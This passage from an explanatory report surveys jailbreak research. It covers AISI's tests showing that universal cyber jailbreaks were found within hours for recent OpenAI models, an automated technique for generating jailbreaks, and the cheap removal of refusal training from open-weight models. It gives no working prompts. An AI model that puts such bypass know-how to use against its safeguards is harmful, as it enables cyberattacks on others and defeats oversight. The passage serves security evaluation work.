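This fortyfold increase is good evidence that safeguards can make attacks harder, but it can't show which safeguard was responsible. AISI mentions safety training, real-time monitoring such as Constitutional Classifiers, and faster repairs, and companies had introduced several of these together. The comparison also covers jailbreaks in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of defences that follow a conversation.

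Not all systems improved. AISI found that jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful request were often much easier, and that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that jailbreaking the latest models takes about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the provider. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

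People who run open-weight models can remove the refusal training cheaply, switch off any monitor and ignore account bans.

AISI's later tests suggest that a few hours of expert work can still be enough to bypass a model's safeguards, at least for cyberattacks. AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that it also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

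The security company Penligent describes similar results for GPT-5.6. It says that, according to OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI reportedly fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

Hours of expert work may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool needs computing time and many attempts more than skill, which makes message limits and bans more important.

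Once an expert finds a universal jailbreak, other people can copy it. The ten-minute attack in AISI's comparison used a weakness that was already public. A defence that takes seven hours to break could therefore barely slow later attackers if someone publishes the method and the provider is slow to fix the weakness.
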